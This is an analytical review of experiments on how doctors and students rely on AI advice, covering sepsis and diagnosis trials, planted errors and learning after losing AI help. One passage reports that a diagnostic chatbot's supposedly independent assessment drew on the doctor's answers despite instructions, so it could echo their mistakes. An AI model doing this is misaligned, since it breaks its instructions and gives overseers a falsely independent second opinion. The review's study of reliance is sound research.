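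Asking for a first decision may change how people use the advice, as it did in the experiments on estimates. The alternative is to have some people decide the same cases without advice. That shows how often advice changes decisions, but not which people changed their minds.

### Equal compliance, unequal results

Suppose two groups of doctors each face 100 yes-or-no decisions in which their first answer differs from the AI's. For each group, the AI is right in 60 cases and the doctors are right in the other 40.

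| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (60 cases) | 54 | 36 |
| Switched to wrong advice (40 cases) | 6 | 24 |
| Compliance | 60% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Right final answers | 88 | 52 |

Doctors in Group B switched in 60% of cases when the advice was right and in 60% when it was wrong. They would have got 60 answers right by always following the advice, so trying to choose when to follow it lowered their score.

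We can add another 100 cases in which each group's first answers matched the advice and were right 90 times. Nobody has a reason to change these answers. Group A has now ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 16 of the 50 cases where the advice was wrong. Under the traditional view, this would be 32% over-reliance, although in 10 of those 16 cases the doctors had made the mistake before seeing any advice.

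### The sepsis experiment

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited people with no expertise in the task. By contrast, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 228 American critical-care doctors, run from October to December 2025. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

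The AI searched hospital records for the 100 most similar past cases, grouped them by treatment, and recommended the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. This method has the same flaw as comparing users of AI with non-users, because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is. For example, they wean recovering patients off vasopressors, so weaning can look safer than it is.

When the researchers checked the AI against the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases because doctors most want help with those. As a result, much of the advice was poor even though no one had planted mistakes in it.

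Each doctor read four to six cases and chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans for each. Five specialists had already rated every plan from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's output, and a decision counted as optimal if the doctor chose the top-rated plan for that case. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every doctor also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

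| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |

Doctors did best with the single recommendation, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect them from the AI's mistakes. With it, their odds of an optimal decision were about twice those of doctors who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12).

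It is less clear that the recommendation was better than no advice. The odds ratio was 1.69 (interval 1.10 to 2.58), but the p-value was 0.077 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The preregistered analysis, which the researchers moved to the supplement because it is harder to interpret, used the full ratings from 1 to 7 and gave smaller effects. The odds ratio for the recommendation was 1.46 compared with options to avoid (p = 0.049) and 1.22 compared with no advice (interval 0.89 to 1.67).

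Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that doctors with the recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have scored by always following it. But doctors scored 47.1% without the AI, so ignoring it would also have beaten 31.8%. Comparing doctors' scores with and without the advice is a better test of whether they used it well, and the evidence from that comparison is weaker.

### Advice that shifts decisions to a nearby plan

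Doctors given a recommendation chose that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, so the advice raised the rate by about 19 percentage points. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so there is little sign that doctors could tell which ones to accept.

The researchers then looked at plans adjacent to the recommended one. They had arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted a plan as adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other.

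| Quality of the recommendation | Chose an adjacent plan without advice | Chose an adjacent plan with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so moving part of the way towards bad advice often improved a decision. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". One case concerned a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The share of doctors who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed was 24 points higher with the recommendation than without it, although the AI couldn't recommend conditional plans. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would count all of these decisions as rejections. (Weight of advice captures partial movement, but only when the decision is a number.)

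The researchers take the table as evidence that doctors adapted advice selectively, depending on its quality. A general pull towards whatever the AI recommended could produce much the same pattern. When the recommendation was good, nearly half of unaided doctors were already one step away from it, so a pull would move many of them onto it. When it was poor, most unaided doctors were further away, so a pull would bring some of them next to it. The benefit would then depend on the AI's mistakes being close to the right answer. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. The percentages also imply that the recommendation was good in only about two of the six cases, so the pattern may reflect peculiarities of those cases.

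Over-reliance was easier to see in the other two arms. When the AI suggested poor options to consider, 17.8% of doctors chose one of them, compared with 1.8% of unaided doctors. When the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Doctors diagnosing with a language model

In trials of language models, doctors can ask their own questions, so the quality of the advice depends partly on what they ask. The best-known early trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Several of the same researchers later tested a more structured way of working with a chatbot in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Pakistan, a lower-middle-income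 country.

| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues | Pakistan trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Nov–Dec 2023 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | Dec 2024–May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | customised GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Doctors | 50, United States | 70, United States | 58, Pakistan |
| Training in the tool | none described | short demonstration | 20 hours |
| Score without AI | 74% | 75% | 43% |
| Score with AI | 76% | 82% to 85% | 71% |
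| AI alone | 92% | 87% | about 83% |

In all three trials, doctors worked through up to six written cases. Graders gave points for correct diagnoses, but also for listing plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, so the scores are not the share of diagnoses that were right. This scoring may favour a model that writes thorough lists.

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, or those resources alone. More than half of the doctors had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month. The GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher, with an interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Dismissing correct suggestions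 would be under-reliance, but the trial can't show whether this happened because nobody recorded what the doctors thought before they consulted GPT-4.

Everett and colleagues recorded first answers in one of their two arms, where doctors worked alone before giving their answers to the AI. The AI then wrote its own assessment and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. The doctors' scores rose by 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6). The score for final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. But no group revised its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. In the other arm, doctors saw the AI's view first and scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the first arm's final score.

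The researchers also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent assessment drew on the doctor's answers, despite instructions not to. This is a problem for any measure of reliance. When a chatbot repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor has no conflicting advice to weigh, and the standard measures exclude such cases because both answers are wrong.

In Pakistan, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The researchers' university, LUMS, says the study suggests that access alone is not enough and that training is essential. The trial didn't test that, because doctors in both arms had taken the 20-hour course. Comparing it with the trial by Goh and colleagues doesn't show the effect of training either, because the Pakistani doctors had a newer model and scored much lower without AI, which left more room for improvement. To measure that effect, researchers would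 have to randomise the course as well as access to the model.

According to LUMS, doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. These cases tended to involve warning signs or context that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the differences in performance could be due to chance, but they suggest that doctors would at times have done worse if they had just copied the AI.

### Planting mistakes in the advice

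When an AI is usually right, doctors see too few wrong answers for a small trial to measure over-reliance, so researchers can plant errors in its advice. Qazi's team did this between June and August 2025, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). They randomly assigned 44 Pakistani doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, to see either GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations or a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

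Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed version scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed version contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 28 points. If they also affected only the 70% of doctors who consulted the AI, those doctors lost about 40 points on these cases (28 / 0.7).

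The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, meaning uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no arm without advice. If doctors score 60% on a case without advice and 88% with correct advice, those who reject wrong advice every time will still score 60%, a 28-point drop without any over-reliance.

The published averages imply a score of about 62% on the flawed cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), again assuming that the errors didn't affect scores on the other cases. Unaided doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial scored 43%. The two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so the comparison doesn't show that flawed advice was better than none.

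A baseline without advice can show directly whether bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. Correct advice increased the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, though "chance" here presumably means odds.

### What could the doctor have known?

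A doctor can't know in advance which advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 60%, and the doctor can't tell from a case which of them to believe. The doctor's best policy is to follow the AI every time, but this gives a relative self-reliance of zero on the standard measures. Similarly, the doctors in Group B of the worked example would have got 8 more answers right by always following the advice, but their relative self-reliance would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.

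Raees and Papangelis don't regard blanket compliance as appropriate even where it improves performance, because the person is not judging the advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, instead separate two ideas. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance on whether following it was a sensible policy. On the second standard, a doctor should follow the advice when

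P(advice is right, given what the doctor knows) > P(own answer is right, given what the doctor knows)

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) develops this idea, arguing that the usual definition confuses two difficulties: knowing how often the AI is right in general, and making the best decision from the information in a particular case. Telling doctors the AI's accuracy may help with the first but won't teach them to spot an unusual case. The paper also objects that the usual definition treats all mistakes alike. Rejecting advice that is 90% likely to be right in favour of an answer that is 60% likely to be right lowers expected accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the probabilities are 71% and 70%, the loss is 1 point, which hardly counts as a mistake.

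People can do better than a blanket policy if they can check the advice. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only "yes" has to trust the AI or solve the maze, but if the AI also draws the path, they can trace it in seconds. In their survey of AI explanations, people could verify the answer this way in only five of 29 results, and only those five clearly showed that explanations helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. Advice on sepsis treatment is much harder to check, because nobody can quickly work out what would happen to the patient under each plan.

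A hospital still needs the outcome-graded figures, because following wrong advice harms patients even when it was reasonable to follow it. But those figures can be unfair to the doctors. In the sepsis experiment, the AI had a good overall record, but the researchers chose a kind of case it handled badly. A few doctors wrote afterwards that they wanted to know how accurate the AI was. In the trial with planted mistakes, half the cases contained an error, probably far more than the doctors would have expected from their experience with GPT-4o.

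A doctor who accepted a planted mistake may still be at fault if the case notes contained enough evidence to reject it. Researchers could check by showing the same notes and flawed advice to independent specialists, giving them plenty of time and not telling them that anything was wrong. If nearly all the specialists caught an error, a doctor who missed it probably failed to use the available information. If hardly any did, following the advice was reasonable despite the bad outcome.

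## Practising with AI and then working without it: mathematics and reading

A doctor needs to know enough medicine to notice a planted mistake. People acquire much of that knowledge by working through problems themselves, so they may learn less if an AI does the work for them. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and test everyone unaided. People have learned from advice if they do better on that test than similar people who never had the advice. Doing better while the advice is available isn't enough, because a student may be copying answers. The kitchen players never took an unaided test, so we can't tell how they would have played without help, even from their cross-compliance with tips they hadn't seen.

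### What an unaided test has to control

Every arm should take the same test without AI, because whether practising with AI harmed students' learning depends on how their test scores compare with those of students who practised without it. A fall from 80% in practice with AI to 60% on the later test doesn't by itself show harm, because the test may have been harder or the AI's help may have raised the practice scores.

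Tests of learning also have to ensure that students can't use AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought that students were learning more.

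The test problems should be new, because someone who remembers that the answer to question 5 was 11/20 can write it down again without being able to add fractions. But they should need the same methods as the practice problems, or the test will measure skills that the practice couldn't have improved. Results can differ between familiar and less familiar material. In a mathematics experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the modest gains on a delayed test were concentrated in one exercise that students had practised.

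Researchers should also state how long after practice the test took place. People who worked out an answer may forget it more slowly than people who read it, and a test five minutes after practice can't measure that difference.

### GPT-4 in mathematics lessons

In autumn 2023, two of the researchers from the kitchen study, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, ran a trial with four colleagues at a large high school in Turkey. They released *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) as a working paper and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

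Nearly 1,000 students aged roughly 14 to 17 took part in four 90-minute lessons. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to try hard in the exam but also to copy answers in practice.

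The researchers randomised about 50 classes among three arms. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could see the current problem. The third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers had supplied the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem. The tutor was told to ask what the student had tried, give as little help as possible at first, and never provide the full solution, though it could confirm a correct answer.

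The main analysis covers 839 students. It excludes honours classes because the school hadn't assigned students to them at random. For the two AI arms, each score below is the control group's average plus that arm's estimated effect, and the intervals are based on the published standard errors.

| Arm | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
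| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. These widely quoted figures are percentages of the control group's low average scores, and the differences are about 14 and 5 percentage points. The exam loss is also uncertain. The preregistered analysis, a simple comparison of averages, put it at 3.5 points, or 11%. The published confidence interval for that estimate excludes zero, but it seems to have been calculated as if students in the same class were independent, although they share a teacher. With the main analysis's margin of error, it would include zero. Other versions of the main analysis gave losses of 4 to 7 points, so the estimates consistently show a loss, but its size isn't well established.

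GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had used a textbook. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have thought that both helped students learn.

The students also misjudged their own learning. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

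#### Were students copying?

When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic slip in 8%. Students could therefore have done badly in the exam because they learned wrong methods from GPT Base, or because they copied its answers and learned nothing.

The researchers favour copying as the explanation, for three reasons. First, students were used to arithmetic and should have caught the AI's arithmetic slips more easily than its wrong methods, but both kinds of error lowered their practice scores by similar amounts. Second, wrong methods had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests students had not absorbed them. Third, students often asked for answers outright. In the first lesson, 67% of their opening messages to GPT Base either asked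 for the answer or repeated the question, and in the fourth lesson 62% still did. By then, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer.

The evidence about the exam is the weakest of these. Students lost an estimated 3 points more on a problem where GPT Base always used a wrong method than on one where it never made a mistake, with an interval from an 11-point loss to a 5-point gain. Some students may well have learned wrong methods. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to give hints, so comparing the two chatbots can't separate the benefit of accuracy from the benefit of withholding answers.

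A more accurate model might not have done less harm. On practice problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, GPT Base raised scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. A current model would get nearly all of the practice problems right, which could make copying more rewarding and the practice scores even more misleading.

### Taking the AI away partway through

In April 2026, a second team reported that people who lose access to AI also give up more often. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. The first two used fraction problems, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

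In the first experiment, all participants worked through 12 fraction problems and then took a test of three more. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, but the sidebar disappeared before the test. GPT-5 had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. Participants knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not when. The control group did all 15 problems without help.

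Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign of low persistence. In the reading experiment, they also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The table shows results from the final three problems, when neither group had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
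|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 122 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The group that had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It skipped significantly more in the first and third, but the difference in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

#### A flaw in the first experiment

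Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't add fractions could still solve three with GPT-5's help, but probably not without it. As a result, the exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The control group lost many of its weakest members, so it would have done better on the test than the AI group even if the AI had no effect.

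This could account for nearly the whole difference. Suppose the excluded people in both groups would have solved 10% of the test problems. The control group's average would then be

(122 × 73 + 41 × 10) / 163 ≈ 57%

and the AI group's would be about 56%. The gap would shrink from 16 points to less than 2.

The researchers recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment, which is the best of the three. Everyone first took a short pretest without AI, and exclusions were based on the pretest and the attention check. Each group lost about 12% of its members. With this fairer comparison and a larger sample, the gap in solved problems fell to about 6 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 12). The reading experiment also used a pretest and found a gap of 13 points, but it had only 168 people, and the interval runs from about 3 to 22.

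#### An old problem in the test

The first of the three problems in the fraction test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice in both experiments. People in either group might have remembered the answer, 11/20, so that problem measured a mixture of memory and skill. It's hard to say which group this favoured, because people in the control group were more likely to have worked the problem out during practice, while those in the AI group were more likely to have entered the correct answer. Comparing the groups on the other two problems alone would avoid the issue.

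### Why might people do worse afterwards?

#### Less practice

The simplest explanation is that people who let an AI solve problems get less practice. They may also miss feedback. In the fraction experiments, anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so the control group had more chances to learn from their mistakes.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

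| Use of AI | People | Solved in test | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | not reported |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who had asked for answers did worst, as the explanation predicts. But the researchers didn't randomise how people used the AI, and they warn that the pattern may not be causal. People who never used it scored 12 points higher on the test than the control group, and the AI can't have caused that difference, because both groups had practised without it. More likely, people who turn down answers are unusually able or determined, and those who ask for them are less so. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy questions, which can't show much about how hard someone will work on a difficult one.

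A chess trial instead randomised the kind of help students got. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained over 200 chess club students for three months. Everyone got automatic tips at important moments, and one randomly assigned group could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. By the end, students in that group were asking for a move every three or four turns. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got only the automatic tips. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the students who could ask for help knew they were relying on it too much.

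This is stronger evidence that people learn less when they can hand over the thinking. It doesn't show that on-demand help is worse than no AI, because both groups had tips.

#### Lower persistence

People may also have been able to solve the test problems but unwilling to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find unaided work slow after getting answers in seconds, and that people who haven't worked alone don't find out what they can do.

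Skipped problems counted as wrong, which explains roughly half the gap in solved problems at most. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 points higher and its solve rate 16 points lower. Even if the group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, skipping would explain only 9 of the 16 points. The same calculation gives 3 of 6 points in the second experiment and 7 of 13 in the third.

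The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers. In the first experiment, the AI group got 71% of the problems they attempted right, compared with 82% for the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third. The AI group may have done worse because they lacked practice or because they didn't try as hard, which is also a lack of persistence but isn't counted as a skip.

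It is unclear how much skipping matters outside these experiments, because participants lost nothing by skipping. In the Turkish school, the exam counted towards students' grades, and those who had used GPT Base still did worse. So low effort on a task with nothing at stake can't be the only reason that AI users do badly on unaided tests.

#### The jolt of losing a tool

Losing something useful in the middle of a task can be annoying or distracting. If this caused the low scores, they might be a poor measure of what people had learned.

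In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar and removed it before the test. It contained worked solutions from the pretest in one experiment and general reading tips in the other. The AI group still did worse, so the change in the screen can't explain the whole result. Disappointment may still explain part of it, because losing an assistant that answers every question is more disappointing than losing a page of tips.

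The school trial offers better evidence. GPT Tutor had helped students more than double their practice scores. They also lost their AI before the exam, and they did about as well as the control group. Losing a valuable tool evidently didn't cause a large drop, unless the tutor had also taught them enough to make up for it. By the fourth lesson, the loss probably didn't surprise them much either.

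The instructions may have contributed to the gap in Liu and colleagues' later experiments. In the second, the researchers encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and to take their time. People in the control group may already have had their working in front of them when the test began. In the reading experiment, the researchers again encouraged only the control group to take their time. Giving both groups the same advice just before the test would have removed this difference.

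Another trial arm could distinguish a general loss of persistence from a lack of practice. Participants would answer reading questions with AI and then take the fraction test without it, while a control group would do both without AI. The AI group would have had no less practice with fractions than the control group, so if it skipped more fraction questions, the AI must have reduced participants' willingness to work.

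### What an immediate test can't show

Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI, and the school held its exams in the same lesson as the practice, so neither study shows how long the effect lasts. The gap between the groups might close if the annoyance of losing the tool passes within an hour, or if the control group forgets what it had just practised. It could grow if working through a problem leaves a more lasting memory than reading its solution.

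The few trials with longer delays suggest that some of the loss lasts. In the chess trial, the group with on-demand help was still behind weeks after training ended, when any initial disruption from losing the help should have passed. In *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, André Barcaui gave university students a surprise test 45 days after they had learned about AI either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. Those who had studied with ChatGPT tended to remember less, as Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*.

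A 15-minute session also can't show what happens when people use AI every day. They might gradually lose skills, or they might notice the problem and start asking for hints instead of answers. So far, the evidence spanning several years comes from non-randomised studies. In the ALEKS data, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The drop in supervised test results is consistent with students practising less and learning less, but its interval is wide, from 2% to 44% lower odds of a correct answer.

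Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. They compared how results changed for students who had started using AI and for those who hadn't yet. Homework scores rose by 18% after students started using AI, but scores in closed-book monthly exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop appeared only after about two years, far longer than any of these trials lasted. Students chose when to start, so some may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

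## Learning from AI examples, hints and guidance

In the school and fraction experiments, people who had practised with a chatbot did worse once they lost it. Some trials have found the opposite. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on writing cover letters. People who practised with an AI tool made less effort than people who practised alone, yet later wrote better letters without it. The figures below come from the paper's February 2026 version.

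### Practising cover letters

All three experiments recruited adults online. Participants spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter as a pretest, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. They then practised on another letter, and some of them had an AI tool that instantly rewrote letters according to these principles. Finally, all participants took a seven-minute test in which they rewrote a new letter without AI.

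The first experiment, registered in November 2024 as *Coach not Crutch* (2024), randomly assigned 2,238 people to practise with the AI tool, practise without it or skip the practice. People with the tool typed less than those who practised alone and rated their effort lower, at 5.9 out of 10 compared with 6.5. They also spent slightly less time practising, but that difference isn't statistically significant in the paper's supplement.

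The table shows how much better one group wrote than another without AI, in standard deviations. The 95% intervals are based on the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Test in the same session | Test one day later |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (2,238 people)** | | |
| AI tool, compared with no practice | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.57) |
| AI tool, compared with practising alone | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.49) | 0.41 (0.30 to 0.52) |
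| **Second experiment (2,997 people)** | | |
| AI tool, compared with web search | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.56) | – |
| AI tool, compared with human editors | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | – |
| **Third experiment (2,003 people)** | | |
| AI tool, compared with practising alone | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.45) | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.50) |
| Only seeing an AI-written letter, compared with practising alone | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.53) |

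GPT-4o graded the letters from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles. In the first experiment, people who had practised with the tool averaged 5.0 in the test, compared with 4.5 for those who had practised alone. Since the tool applied the same principles, this score partly measures how well people imitated it. Nearly half of the gain came from formatting, such as putting important points in bold. The formatting score rose from 2.8 to 3.9, while the score for short words and simple sentences rose by only 0.2.

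Lira and colleagues also found a small benefit from the tool when they asked people to compare pairs of letters as if they were hiring. Letters by people who had used the tool won 54% of their comparisons, against 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for people who hadn't practised.

### What each control group rules out

The group that practised alone shows that the gain from the AI tool did not come simply from practice, which a comparison with no practice could not have shown. Those who practised alone did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who skipped practice (interval −0.01 to 0.19). After practising alone, each person also saw one improvement to their letter suggested by GPT-4o, but this evidently taught them little.

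The second experiment compared the AI tool with other outside help. Everyone first rewrote a cover letter alone, then came back to revise it with the tool, web search results or comments from a professional editor. The web group could browse a copy of Google's results for cover letter examples. They learned less than the AI group, so access to examples and tips on the web wasn't enough to match the tool. But the median person whose browsing the researchers recorded spent only 1.3 minutes on it, and would have had to work out how a stranger's letter applied to their own.

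The editors had 25 years of experience on average and cost $5 a letter. They sent each participant comments and a rewritten version of the letter, so this group had personal help too. The AI group still scored higher in the test, by 0.20 standard deviations when GPT-4o graded the letters and 0.12 when Anthropic's Claude did. In the hiring comparisons, both groups' letters won 51% of the time. The safest conclusion is that people learned about as much from the tool as from the editors.

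### Learning by example

In the third experiment, one group read an AI-written version of a letter instead of practising by rewriting it themselves. They weren't told that an AI had written it. They spent about two minutes less than people who practised with the tool and did about as well in the test, scoring 0.03 standard deviations higher, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.14.

Reading a good letter seems to be enough to produce the whole gain, because people who only read one did no worse than those who practised with the tool. Editing the tool's output may even have been a distraction, since the AI-written version scored 7.8 but people who practised with the tool submitted letters that averaged 6.2.

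Everyone had already received the advice to "use enough formatting but no more" in the lesson, but it doesn't specify how much is enough in a cover letter. An example shows how much at a glance, and a person can apply the same layout to the next letter. This would explain why formatting improved most.

The experiment doesn't show that an AI has to write the example. A teacher could write one good letter for everyone, but no group received only a good human-written letter. The editors' rewrites scored lower than the AI's, which might explain why people learned slightly less from them, but the researchers didn't randomise the quality of the examples. Among people who used the tool, those who got a better rewrite didn't write noticeably better letters in the test (correlation 0.06), perhaps because the rewrites were all similar.

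The first experiment gives stronger evidence than the third that the benefit lasted a day. The third experiment's follow-up pools three batches of participants. In the preregistered batch, the tool's advantage over practising alone was only 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm.

### Hints in mathematics

A finished letter shows how to write the next one. With an equation, the answer alone doesn't show how to solve another, but a worked solution might. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 between February and May 2023 in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They randomly assigned online workers to one of three kinds of help and one of four topics in algebra or statistics. Participants answered three questions, practised on five problems, then answered the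 same three questions again without help.

During practice, everyone found out whether each answer was right and could ask for the correct one. The control group got nothing more. A second group could also see hints written by human tutors, and a third could see ChatGPT's full worked solutions, which the researchers also called hints. The analysis covers the 274 people who finished, out of 394 recruited.

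| Help during practice | People | Score before | Score after | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (control) | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Human tutors' hints | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT's hints | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the control group (p = 0.011), but the human-hint group didn't (p = 0.087). The two hint groups didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.416), so these results don't show that ChatGPT's hints were better. The ChatGPT group also had more room to improve, because it started about 10 points lower. This was partly because chance put more of its members in the hardest topic. With the four topics weighted equally, final scores were 54% for the control group and 62% for both hint groups. That fits the paper's title, although a trial of this size can't establish that two kinds of help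 are equivalent.

ChatGPT's hints had failed a quality check on 32% of problems, and participants saw only hints that had passed. The trial therefore tested ChatGPT with a human checking its work. Both hint groups spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with under six for the control group, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Because the final questions repeated the first three, the test couldn't show whether people could solve new problems.

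In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, online participants practised mathematics problems with either the answer alone or an explanation written in advance by GPT-4. Some saw this help before trying the problem and others only afterwards. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, gives approximate scores for a later test.

| Help | Saw the help first | Tried the problem first |
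|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50–52% | 52–55% |
| Answer and standard explanation | 50–55% | 65–70% |
| Answer and customised explanation | 55–60% | 65–70% |

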